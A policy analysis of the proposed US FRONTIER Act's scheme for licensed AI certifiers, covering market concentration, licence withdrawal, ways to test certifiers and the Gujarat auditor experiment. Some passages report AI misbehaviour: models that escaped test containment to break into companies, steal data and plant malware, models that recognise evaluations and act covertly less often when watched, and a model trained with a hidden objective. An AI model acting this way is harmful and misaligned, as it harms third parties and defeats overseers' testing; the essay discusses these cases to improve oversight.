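*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that much of the necessary expertise already exists. It names METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models for dangerous behaviour, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, along with leading cybersecurity companies and large audit firms. Irregular, which tests the security of frontier models, would be another candidate. King expects former AI engineers, insurance specialists and staff from government safety institutes to found more such organisations.

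None of these organisations yet does the whole job described in the bill, which covers a developer's governance as well as every kind of catastrophic risk. Neither a biology specialist nor an accounting firm that had never tried to break a model's safeguards could do it alone. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, told Kahn that "dream teams" could combine people from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, non-profits and universities. Such teams might take some time after they are announced to become reliable.

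The supply of qualified people is a tighter constraint than the number of organisations. Kahn notes that few people have the right mix of technical and governance skills, and that AI developers often hire them away with lucrative offers. If the government closed an IVO, its staff could in principle continue their work at a competitor. They might equally join a developer, and the country would lose some of its capacity to test models. Rules on independence could reduce the supply further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a waiting period for anyone who moves between the AI industry and auditing, in either direction. This would make it harder for developers to reward a friendly auditor with a job, but it would also keep some of the best-qualified people out of auditing for a time.

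Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes similar shortages in the wider market for testing AI products. A large company looking for an evaluator tends to call one of a "handful of recognized names", because no accreditation shows who else is competent. Many evaluators also do business with the companies whose systems they might assess. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" at present. The FRONTIER Act would require every applicant to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. Applying this requirement strictly might rule out several of the most experienced candidates, but relaxing it would mean licensing certifiers with conflicts of interest.

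Fathom also reports that open-ended liability discourages organisations from entering the market. The FRONTIER Act would largely remove this obstacle by protecting IVOs from most lawsuits. This would probably bring in more certifiers, which would make licences easier to withdraw.

### One evaluator's mistake can reach several clients

Counting licensed certifiers may understate how concentrated the market is. The bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of its assessment to specialists, although the IVO remains fully responsible for the result. If the government licensed four IVOs and all of them hired the same laboratory to test whether models can help make biological weapons, developers would appear to have four independent certifiers, but a single laboratory would do all the testing for one of the gravest risks.

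If the laboratory's tests were badly flawed, all four IVOs might have verified models that fell below the federal standard. The July text would then require the government to withdraw all four licences, because the IVOs had not reported the faults. No official would want to leave the country without a licensed certifier, so officials would be tempted to conclude that the models had met the standard after all.

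Test incidents in 2026 showed how much can depend on a single outside organisation. Freedman and Hadfield recount how a contractor's mistake gave Anthropic's models internet access during testing. The models then broke into three other companies, taking data from one and leaving malware at another. Nobody detected the break-ins at the time. Anthropic found them months later, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own.

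Several incidents led back to one outside organisation. This shows that failures can be linked when evaluations share a supplier, although it does not measure how concentrated the whole market is. The licensing rules could limit the danger by requiring IVOs to disclose shared subcontractors and by barring any one specialist from handling the same risk for every developer. At first there may be too few specialists for the second rule to work.

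### Would limits on market share and easier switching help?

Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers may be too few to sustain competition among certifiers, and the FRONTIER Act's top tier might not be much larger. They propose easier switching, licences from several countries and limits on market share.

A limit on market share would prevent one certifier from becoming too important to close, but it could also leave a developer without a certifier when the government withdrew a licence. If there were five developers and each certifier could have at most two clients, the developers would need at least three certifiers. With only three, two would be full and the third would have room for one more client. If one of the full certifiers lost its licence, only one of its two clients could move to another certifier. The government would need to allow emergency exceptions to the limit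 or license more certifiers than the minimum. Too low a limit would also make each certifier dependent on one or two developers.

Easier switching has a similar drawback, because a developer that dislikes a critical report could use it to find a more lenient certifier. The law could let a developer leave at once if its certifier lost its licence, but require official approval to leave a certifier in good standing before the end of a fixed term. Developers could then move quickly when a licence is withdrawn, without strict certifiers becoming more likely to lose clients the rest of the time.

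Certifiers licensed in several countries could grow larger and depend less on American clients. European and Asian developers that fell outside the FRONTIER Act might need certifiers under their own countries' laws. A certifier with ten clients around the world could afford to lose a difficult American one. When the United States needed a replacement, it could also license an experienced foreign certifier, if it trusted that certifier with access to its most advanced models. National security concerns may make that difficult.

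Foreign licences would also affect how much certifiers fear withdrawal. If other governments still recognised a certifier that had lost its American licence, it would keep part of its business. If they all followed the American decision, the penalty would be larger, but the certifier's clients in every country would need a replacement at once. Hadfield and Clark suggest that poorer countries could rely on oversight by richer ones. This saves money, but an error or delay by the leading regulator would then affect every country that relied on it.

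### Lawsuits, elections and the power to withdraw

A certifier that lost its licence under the FRONTIER Act could challenge the decision in court, much as ACICS did. The dispute would often be about whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Experts can disagree sharply about that, so the certifier would have more to argue over than if it had missed a deadline or made a false statement. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on withdrawal. If a panel answered the certifier's evidence point by point, the decision would take longer but would be more likely to survive the court challenge.

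Political control is harder to guard against. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who grants and withdraws licences, so a new administration could soon appoint its own. That official could license a certifier that a predecessor had removed, if the licensing rules allowed it to reapply. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their scheme cannot make up for a lack of political will, and mention the fear that a country with a large lead in AI may not want to slow its own developers.

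Brundage and colleagues propose putting some distance between politicians and licensing through a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. They base it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the audit regulator that Congress created after the Enron scandal. Politics has still affected that board. The SEC, which oversees it, removed its chairman in 2021, a few months after a change of administration. A separate body could make abrupt reversals less likely, but a determined government could still change its leadership or its rules.

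### Would annual reviews or a plan to transfer clients help?

The FRONTIER Act would require the GAO to report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and independence, and barriers to entry. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion article by Amuse on X, warns that assessment could become a bottleneck and credits the bill's sponsors for this requirement. The reports could reveal that every IVO was fully booked, or that they all relied on the same laboratory, before the government needed to close one.

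The first report might come too early to reveal much. It would be due within a year of the bill becoming law, but the government would have six months to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire a certifier. Later reports would be more useful if somebody acted on them, but the history of auditing is discouraging. The GAO documented the dominance of the four large audit firms in 2003. In 2008 it found that the market was still highly concentrated, but concluded that this did not call for immediate action. The same four firms still dominate the audits of large American companies.

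A more practical annual exercise would be to work out who would take over each IVO's clients if it lost its licence tomorrow, and how long that would take. Large American banks already have to write plans for their own orderly failure. A certifier's plan could name a replacement certifier for each client, with enough qualified staff and security clearances to start work within weeks. If no replacement existed, the government would at least know which certifier it could not do without, and could recruit others while there was still time.

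The July text sets out no procedure for transferring clients, but parts of it would make one easier to create. The developer must keep its own copy of assessment reports and supporting materials, so a new IVO would not have to depend on a failed competitor's cooperation. The records might still be hard to use. Fathom says evaluators in the wider market work out new criteria with each client, which makes results difficult to compare between firms. Common formats for test data and reports would let a replacement IVO check old findings instead of starting again.

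Developers would also need a short grace period, because the bill's daily penalties for failing to hire an IVO might otherwise apply to a developer that had done nothing wrong. The bill already gives a developer that enters the top tier up to 90 days to hire an IVO, and Congress could give the same time to one whose certifier had lost its licence. American colleges had 18 months after the first decision against ACICS, and the EU's AI Act lets some certificates remain valid for nine months after the certifier loses its authorisation, but a frontier developer might release several new models in that time.

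A period without an IVO would harm the developer less than the public. A college without an accreditor loses federal money, and a medical device without a valid certificate may have to leave the market, but nothing in section 5 of the bill automatically stops a developer from releasing a model while it has no IVO. The government would therefore face less pressure from clients left without a certifier than the Education Department did. Its main worry would be that nobody independent was watching the developer's models.

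A government testing team could fill that gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already develops ways of evaluating advanced models. King wants Congress to increase the centre's technical capacity, though he would leave licensing and enforcement to others. He notes that an earlier draft of the legislation would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre. At AVERI's cost per person, that would pay for more than 200 specialists. Even a quarter of them could take over the most urgent work of one failed IVO for a few months, if Congress gave the centre the access it needed to developers' systems. The government could then close a certifier without first finding a private replacement.

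A transfer plan should also cover the annual compliance audits. These need no licence, so on the face of the July text, an IVO that lost its licence could still carry them out, even for the same developer. The IVO would keep some of its income, and the developer could keep a familiar and perhaps lenient auditor. Congress could prevent this by also barring certifiers that lost their licences for misconduct from the annual audits, while allowing those that had only fallen behind technically to continue this simpler work.

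## Can a government set a high standard and tell which certifiers meet it?

A government can write a demanding standard for AI safety, but disasters caused by certifiers' clients are too rare to show which certifiers meet it. The government therefore has to test the certifiers themselves, and each way of testing them misses something. A loosely worded standard also allows a certifier to be lenient without breaking any rule.

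### What a high standard would require

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act from the US House of Representatives, a model is safe enough if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $20 billion over the next year, and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. A certifier that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent expects a loss of $5 billion and passes the model, while one that puts it at 5 per cent expects a loss of $25 billion and fails it.

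Nobody has enough data on AI catastrophes to prove either estimate wrong. A lenient certifier can therefore choose the lower probability whenever experts disagree, and the higher figure for benefits, without falsifying a test. The definition leaves open whose benefits count, over what period, and whether to subtract the benefits people could have had from a safer model. It is much narrower about harm, counting only risks that the bill defines as catastrophic.

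The test also gets easier to pass as models become more useful. If the benefits rose to $200 billion a year, the same model could pass even with an almost 40 per cent chance each year of the same catastrophe.

A developer might also pass while leaving out cheap precautions. Suppose a $50 million filter would cut the risk in the first example from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which reduces the expected loss by $4.5 billion. The filter is worth buying, but the model would pass without it because its benefits already outweigh its risk. A stricter test would require every precaution that costs less than the expected loss it prevents.

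The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments and could use them to close some of these gaps, for example by requiring all certifiers to use the same estimates of benefits. A fixed ceiling on the probability of catastrophe would go further, but a developer might argue in court that the statute does not allow one.

Hadfield and Clark's "high confidence" principle for bioweapon testing does not consider benefits. Its wording matters most when evidence is thin, because it counts a lack of evidence against the model. A certifier has to show that it searched well enough to have found the danger, whereas under the balancing test it can assign danger a low probability and pass the model because it has seen no sign of it.

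"High confidence" is also vague, since it could mean 90 per cent or 99.9 per cent, but a single expert group would interpret it for every certifier. Under the bill, by contrast, each certifier makes its own estimate of risks and benefits, unless officials set the method when they approve its plan.

Brundage and colleagues propose describing confidence more exactly, using four AI Assurance Levels that depend on how much an auditor has to take on trust. At level 1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so a government that required them today would have no certifiers to license.

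A numerical standard removes most of the certifier's discretion. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard for generative AI under which a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The developer needs at least 500 questions of each kind. Two certifiers with the same questions would reach the same verdict, but a developer could pass the test by training a model to refuse typical dangerous questions while it still answered unusual ones. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that people who have to hit a target pursue the target instead of the purpose behind it. A high standard for catastrophic risk would probably need both a number that officials can enforce and a general principle for dangers the number doesn't cover.

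### Why disasters cannot identify a bad certifier

Suppose each model from a careful certifier's clients has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and each model from a careless certifier's clients has a 1 per cent chance. A model-year is one model in use for one year. After 20 model-years, the careful certifier has a 98 per cent chance of a clean record (0.999²⁰) and the careless one has an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰), so both will usually have clean records.

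If an official initially thinks a certifier is equally likely to be careful or careless, 20 clean model-years would raise the official's estimate of the chance that it is careful to only 55 per cent.

To rule out a 1 per cent yearly risk with 95 per cent confidence, the official needs a clean record of 299 model-years. A careless certifier, whose models each carry that 1 per cent risk, would have less than a 5 per cent chance of achieving it, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05.

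| Yearly risk per model | Chance of no disaster in 20 model-years | Clean model-years needed to rule out this risk | Time needed if 20 models are in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | about 60 | 3 years |
| 1% | 82% | about 300 | 15 years |
| 0.1% | 98% | about 3,000 | 150 years |

The last column pools the whole industry, but a single certifier with four of the 20 models would need 75 years to build up 300 model-years. By then its early record would be useless, because the models, safeguards and attackers would all have changed. The calculation also assumes that the models' risks are independent. If many models shared a weakness, every certifier could have a clean record until somebody exploited it.

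A disaster would be much more informative, but governments want to identify careless certifiers before one happens. If one of the certifier's clients caused a disaster within the first 20 model-years, the chance that the certifier was careless would rise from 50 per cent to about 90.

### Back-checks, planted faults and comparisons

A laboratory can attack a model far more often than anyone can observe a catastrophe. If 300 attacks of a certain kind all fail, the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such attacks succeed. The arithmetic is the same as for model-years, but the testing might take a day instead of 15 years. A back-check that uses such attacks can expose a certifier that skipped tests, invented results or missed a fault that a competent tester would find. Back-checks were part of a reform that led pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat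 to report more truthfully.

There are few enough frontier developers that the government could check every regular report if it had the staff. Five developers with a report every six months would mean ten a year.

Back-checks fail when the second tester misses the same problems as the first. They also measure resistance to particular attacks, and nobody can reliably convert that into a yearly chance of catastrophe. And the developer may have updated the model between the two tests, so a different result does not prove that the certifier was careless. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a second auditor repeat the work with equivalent access, and that auditors record their procedures and reasoning well enough to make this possible.

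Officials can also plant faults and measure how many a certifier misses. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not see its internal workings or training data, failed. This suggests that a poor result may reflect a certifier's access as much as its skill, so an examination should give the certifier the same access it has to its clients' models.

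Officials would need many planted faults to rank certifiers precisely. If a certifier finds 18 out of 20, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. A test of this size can identify a very bad certifier but can't separate a good one from a mediocre one. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. A certifier that knows it is being tested can assign its best people, so officials would do better to hide the fault in an ordinary assignment. They would need a developer's help to do this and would have to keep the faulty model away from the public.

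Neither method shows how a certifier judges ambiguous evidence. Officials could test this by giving several certifiers the same model. A certifier that passes nine models in ten may be lenient, or it may have unusually careful clients. When all the certifiers assess the same model, any differences in their findings must come from the certifiers. Brundage and colleagues propose tracking how closely assessors agree, known as inter-rater reliability, as a measure of audit quality.

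Agreement is reassuring only if the certifiers work independently. If each of four certifiers has a 20 per cent chance of missing a fault, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all four miss it is 0.16 per cent. If they all rely on the same specialist laboratory, the chance is 20 per cent. Officials who assume that a certifier is wrong because it disagrees with the rest may punish the only one that found a real danger, and the others will learn to give the answer they expect their rivals to give. Officials therefore need to investigate why certifiers disagree instead of siding with the majority. Having several certifiers test the same model also gives more outsiders access to the developer's secrets, so a government would probably do this only for a few important models.

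### When a model can recognise a test

All these checks assume that a model behaves the same way in the laboratory as it does in use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) examined one part of this assumption, whether models can tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from each, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the human comparison group scored 92 per cent.

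Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) edited models' written reasoning to add or remove the idea that the situation was a test. The models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international panel that Yoshua Bengio chairs, concludes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which has made testing before release less reliable.

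Volkswagen's diesel cars caused a similar problem until 2015. Their software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers designed the deception, but an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, every certifier's report will be too favourable, and a back-check will repeat the error. A certifier with more realistic tests will find faults that its competitors cannot reproduce, and may look unreliable as a result. Brundage and colleagues want tests to resemble real use as closely as possible, and want developers to promise not to train models on test material. Auditors could hide markers in that material to check later whether a developer had broken its promise.

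Evidence from real use helps because nobody has to set up a test to get it. Near misses, in which something goes wrong without causing a catastrophe, are especially useful because they should be more common than catastrophes. If there were 100 near misses for every catastrophe, models with a 1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe would have about 20 near misses in 20 model-years, while models with a 0.1 per cent risk would have about two. Officials could see that difference, provided the ratio of near misses to catastrophes was similar for both groups.

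The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. The term covers stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), loss of control, certain kinds of deception by a model, and actual catastrophic harm. This leaves a large gap, because the definition would not obviously cover a model giving someone useful instructions for a biological weapon if that person never caused any harm. Deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

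Judging certifiers by near-miss counts can also penalise honest reporting. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that hardly looks, so its certifier will appear to have the more dangerous client. Members of the public could submit reports too, which would help reveal incidents that a developer overlooked or concealed. If a developer reports no incidents for a long time, officials should treat that as a reason to inspect its monitoring rather than as proof of safety.

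### What the FAA missed at Boeing

Officials can also review a certifier's tests, staff and records. This reveals missing tests, unqualified assessors and outdated methods before they lead to a bad decision. Clark and Hadfield describe an international programme for medical devices in which officials also observe private auditors at work. But a certifier may be more careful while officials are watching, and its staff may not follow its written procedures, however good they are. Reviewers may also prefer familiar methods to better ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, which makes it harder to relax those criteria afterwards.

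Reading documents takes less work than repeating tests, so a supervisor with too few staff may do little else. This can lead to fatal accidents, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s oversight of Boeing shows. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to a unit inside the company. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people.

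Under an earlier system, the FAA had appointed individual engineers to check a manufacturer's work. The manufacturer paid them, but they reported directly to the FAA. The newer system let the manufacturer choose and manage the staff, while the FAA made spot checks. According to Clark and Hadfield, the Transportation Department's Inspector General had reported serious weaknesses years before the crashes:

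- In 2011, an analysis of FAA audits from 2005 to 2008 found 45 cases in which the agency had not caught failures in the certification of safety systems. Some files contained no evidence that critical tests on a new engine component had ever taken place.
- In 2012, investigators confirmed complaints that FAA managers had overruled staff who tried to hold Boeing to account. Staff had wanted to remove an administrator of Boeing's certification unit, for example.
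- In 2015, investigators found that inspectors concentrated on checklists and minor paperwork errors instead of safety-critical systems. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people but had reviewed the work of only nine in a year. The FAA's method for deciding how many inspectors it needed left out its Boeing office altogether.

These reports concerned the whole system of delegation, so they do not prove that more inspectors would have caught the fault in MCAS. Boeing's documents were part of the problem. *Flawed analysis, failed oversight* (Gates, 2019), in the *Seattle Times*, reported that the safety analysis Boeing gave the FAA listed 0.6 degrees as the most MCAS could move the tail each time. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, and FAA engineers told Gates they had not known. An inspector could have discovered the change by comparing the documents with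 the aircraft, but not by reading the documents alone.

The same thing could happen if a developer weakened a safeguard after its certifier had finished testing. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to confirm that the system they tested is the one in use, and assurances to lapse when an important assumption behind them no longer holds.

AI certifiers would be separate from developers, which would remove one cause of the failure. Boeing's managers had discouraged employees from reporting problems with the software. Clark and Hadfield imagine an independent start-up certifying the aircraft under FAA supervision. But a start-up with Boeing as its main client would also have struggled to refuse approval. Nor would an independent certifier have given the FAA more inspectors or made its managers less friendly with Boeing.

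Hadfield and Clark conclude that supervision needs steady funding. In their scheme, developers' fees would pay for the certifiers' work, but the government would still have to pay experts to check that work. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does not provide steady funding for these checks. Its fee on large developers would cover only the cost of a public register of developers. If the fee also paid for checking certifiers' work, supervision would depend less on each year's budget.

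### Would certifiers want the standard to rise?

Even a well-funded government would learn about many new testing methods from the certifiers that invent them. Whether certifiers reveal those methods depends on how a stricter standard would affect their profits.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a firm can profit from a change that raises its own costs if the change also raises its rivals' costs enough to push the market price up by more than the firm's own costs rise. Suppose every certifier spends $2.5 million on each client and charges $3 million. One of them invents a better test, which would cost it an extra $0.5 million per client but would cost its rivals an extra $2 million. If the test is optional, few developers will pay more for a certifier that finds more problems. If the government makes it compulsory, the rivals have to charge at least $4.5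 million to cover their costs. The inventor can then charge slightly less than that, make almost $1.5 million per client instead of $0.5 million, and take some of its rivals' clients.

The inventor therefore has good reason to show officials what its rivals' tests miss. This is one of the few ways competition could raise the standard above the existing minimum. But a useless test would be just as profitable if rivals found it expensive. Before making a test compulsory, the government should plant faults to check that the test finds problems other methods miss. Better still, the government could require a higher detection rate and let each certifier choose how to achieve it.

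A useful new requirement might still drive some certifiers out of the market, and the government would then be more reluctant to withdraw the licences of those that remained. To reduce this risk, the government could give rivals time to catch up, or require the certifier that invented the test to let them use it for a reasonable fee. The more generous these terms are to rivals, the less the inventor gains from developing another test.

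A certifier may also have a reason to hide what it can do. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) analysed what happens when planners raise an enterprise's future targets because it has performed well. Its managers hold back to avoid harder targets. Suppose certifiers must find 90 per cent of planted faults, and one could find 97 per cent. If it does, the government will raise its target to 97, which will cost it an extra $1 million a year to meet, starting next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, that future cost is worth $9 million today. A $3 million prize for excellent work would not cover it, so the certifier would do better to find only 91 per cent and hide its ability to find more.

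Competition can weaken this effect if the government bases each certifier's target on what the others achieve, because a certifier then cannot keep its own target low by hiding its ability. This approach fails if certifiers agree to hold back together, which is easier when there are only three or four of them. Hadfield and Clark list collusion among the ways competition could break down.

A certifier that finds a better method is most likely to reveal it if the resulting stricter standard would apply to every certifier and cost its rivals more to meet. It is most likely to hide the method if officials would raise the target only for that certifier, or if rivals could copy the method cheaply. The government should therefore raise the minimum for all certifiers at once, at intervals it announces in advance. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly review of the rules for developers' safety frameworks,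 but it sets no timetable for updating the requirements for certifiers' assessments. Certifiers would still have to keep their methods current, because the government would have to withdraw a certifier's licence if technology made its methods obsolete.

Standards may also rise suddenly after an accident. Hadfield and Clark warn that legislators under public pressure might dictate technical details themselves. If developers expected this, they might stop cooperating with certifiers whose requirements could soon be irrelevant, and certifiers would have less reason to invest in better tests.

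## Who should choose and pay the certifier?

Most current laws and bills let the developer choose its certifier, so the developer can reward leniency even if the government tests certifiers carefully. An experiment in India suggests that auditors report far more truthfully when someone other than the company they audit chooses them, pays them and checks their work. Taking the choice away from developers also changes what certifiers compete for, and each alternative has its own weakness.

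### How a fixed fee can reward leniency

California bars certifiers from accepting fees that depend on the result of an audit. This prevents crude bribes, but the developer can still hire another certifier next year. Suppose a certifier makes a profit of $2 million a year from one client and values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. The future profits from keeping that client are worth $18 million. If a strict report would end the relationship, the certifier would lose $18 million by writing one, even though its audit fee doesn't depend on the result.

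AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* identifies this conflict of interest as the main design flaw in current plans for IVOs. It can do damage even if nobody is corrupt. If five honest certifiers differ in how much doubt they will tolerate, developers will gradually move to the most tolerant, and the strict certifiers will lose business even though none of the five has changed its methods.

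The loss of a licence may come too late for the threat of it to deter a certifier. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* gives the example of credit rating agencies before 2008. An agency that refused to inflate its ratings immediately lost business to competitors that would, while the penalties for inflating them were about a decade away and never large enough to threaten its survival. If a certifier expected to lose a $72 million licence in ten years, and valued a dollar a year away at the same 90 cents, the loss would be worth only $25 million to it today.

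AI evaluators already work under similar pressure. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, with no uniform rules to correct it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic California Assembly member, has pointed to the conflict of interest in evaluators' contracts with those companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

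Advocates reply that a lenient certifier risks losing its licence and therefore the income from all its clients. Fathom adds that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be separate organisations, so developers could not set their own pass mark.

Separating the tester from the builder is a weaker safeguard when the builder pays the tester. The advocates' reply therefore depends on the government finding out which certifiers are lenient and acting on it. The Indian state of Gujarat had pollution auditors whom it licensed and could strike off for more than a decade before researchers measured how honest they were.

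### The Gujarat experiment

From 1996, Gujarat required industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an audit every year. The plant hired and paid a certified auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification, and the regulator could then void its reports on other plants.

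In practice, the regulator hardly used the reports because it did not believe them. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), so auditors were presumably inventing some of the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 to join the new system for two years and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

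- **Random assignment:** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- **Payment from a common pool:** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900) per plant in the first year, from money raised for the study. This was enough to cover the average cost of an audit and leave a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
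- **Accuracy pay:** In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the old system without telling the auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

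Under the old system, auditors reported only 7 per cent of plants as over the legal limit for particulates, such as soot from boilers, while back-checks found 59 per cent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new system reduced false reports by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in 20.

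Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. In Gujarat, different incentives made the same firms much more truthful, which bears on a psychological argument by Max Bazerman and others that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

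Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system than among those in the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

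The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because nearly all the reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant over the limit, officials threatened closure or cut off its utilities in under a tenth of cases if the excess was less than 50 per cent, but in over 70 per cent of cases if the plant was more than ten times over. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

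### Why the experiment cannot isolate one reform

Every plant in the new system got all four reforms, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from any one of them, such as random assignment or back-checks. Testing every combination would have required splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few per group for reliable estimates.

The reforms probably depended on one another. Plants that chose their own auditors could still have picked lenient ones, even if a common pool paid the fees. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors without enough money to take proper readings. With higher fees but no back-checks, auditors could have kept the extra money and carried on as before.

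The timing of the results suggests that paying auditors for accuracy may have helped. Reported pollution rose sharply at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, but only at plants in the new system. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because something else might have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also have helped, since auditors who had just had one at a plant in the old system became more accurate at other plants in that system.

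The higher fee probably did not work by making auditors' jobs much more valuable. It was 21,000 rupees above the old average, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real measurements cost about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them. An auditor who switched to real measurements might have earned slightly less per plant than before. The honesty condition suggests paying AI certifiers enough to make their licences valuable, but the Gujarat results show that reports can improve without a large rise in profits, at least when back-checks are frequent.

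The experiment also shows that the power to strike off auditors achieves little when a government does not look for false reports. Withdrawal may still be useful, since back-checks may have worked partly by making auditors fear losing their certification. Auditors had some reason for this fear, although the regulator received only summary results after the first year and could not have used them to punish particular firms.

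### What would carry over to AI

The conflict of interest in Gujarat closely matches the one in AI certification, but the measurements differ. A college and an auditor can measure the same pollutant at the same chimney with the same equipment, whereas two teams testing whether a model would help build a weapon may disagree because the science is immature. Accuracy pay would be hard to base on such a disagreement. It could work better with planted faults, since officials know the right answer in advance.

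A lottery would be less effective because there are so few frontier developers. In the first year, Gujarat had 42 audit firms, and no plant was important to more than a few of them. With five developers, a certifier could expect to be assigned to each of them again, and a developer could promise future consulting work or jobs to whichever certifier the lottery assigned it.

Frequent changes would also be expensive, because each new certifier needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this cost is high. Longer terms would also expose a developer's secrets to fewer certifiers. If officials picked one of five certifiers at random every year, an average of more than three would have seen a given developer's secrets after five years. A three-year term would reduce that number, but give the certifier and the developer more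 time to grow close.

More accurate reports will change developers' behaviour only if the reports have consequences. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because they might otherwise have lost their electricity. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could usually reject its certifier's recommendations without penalty. If certifiers were chosen at random, officials would learn more about an AI system's dangers, but its developer might still not remove them.

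### Should certifiers earn more when they find a problem?

Accuracy pay in Gujarat rewarded auditors for agreeing with the back-check, whether the plant was clean or dirty. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a model of Clark and Hadfield's regulatory market to show how a tempting alternative for governments, paying AI certifiers for each unsafe developer they catch, could fail.

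The model has 50 certifiers and 50 AI companies, with a government that sets the certifiers' rewards. Each certifier first decides whether to invest in good testing. In the main example, a careful certifier, which invests, detects an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, and a careless one never does. Each company sees whether its certifier is careful before deciding how to behave. It may always be safe, always cut corners, or be safe only under a careful certifier. Over time, certifiers and companies copy the peers who earn the most.

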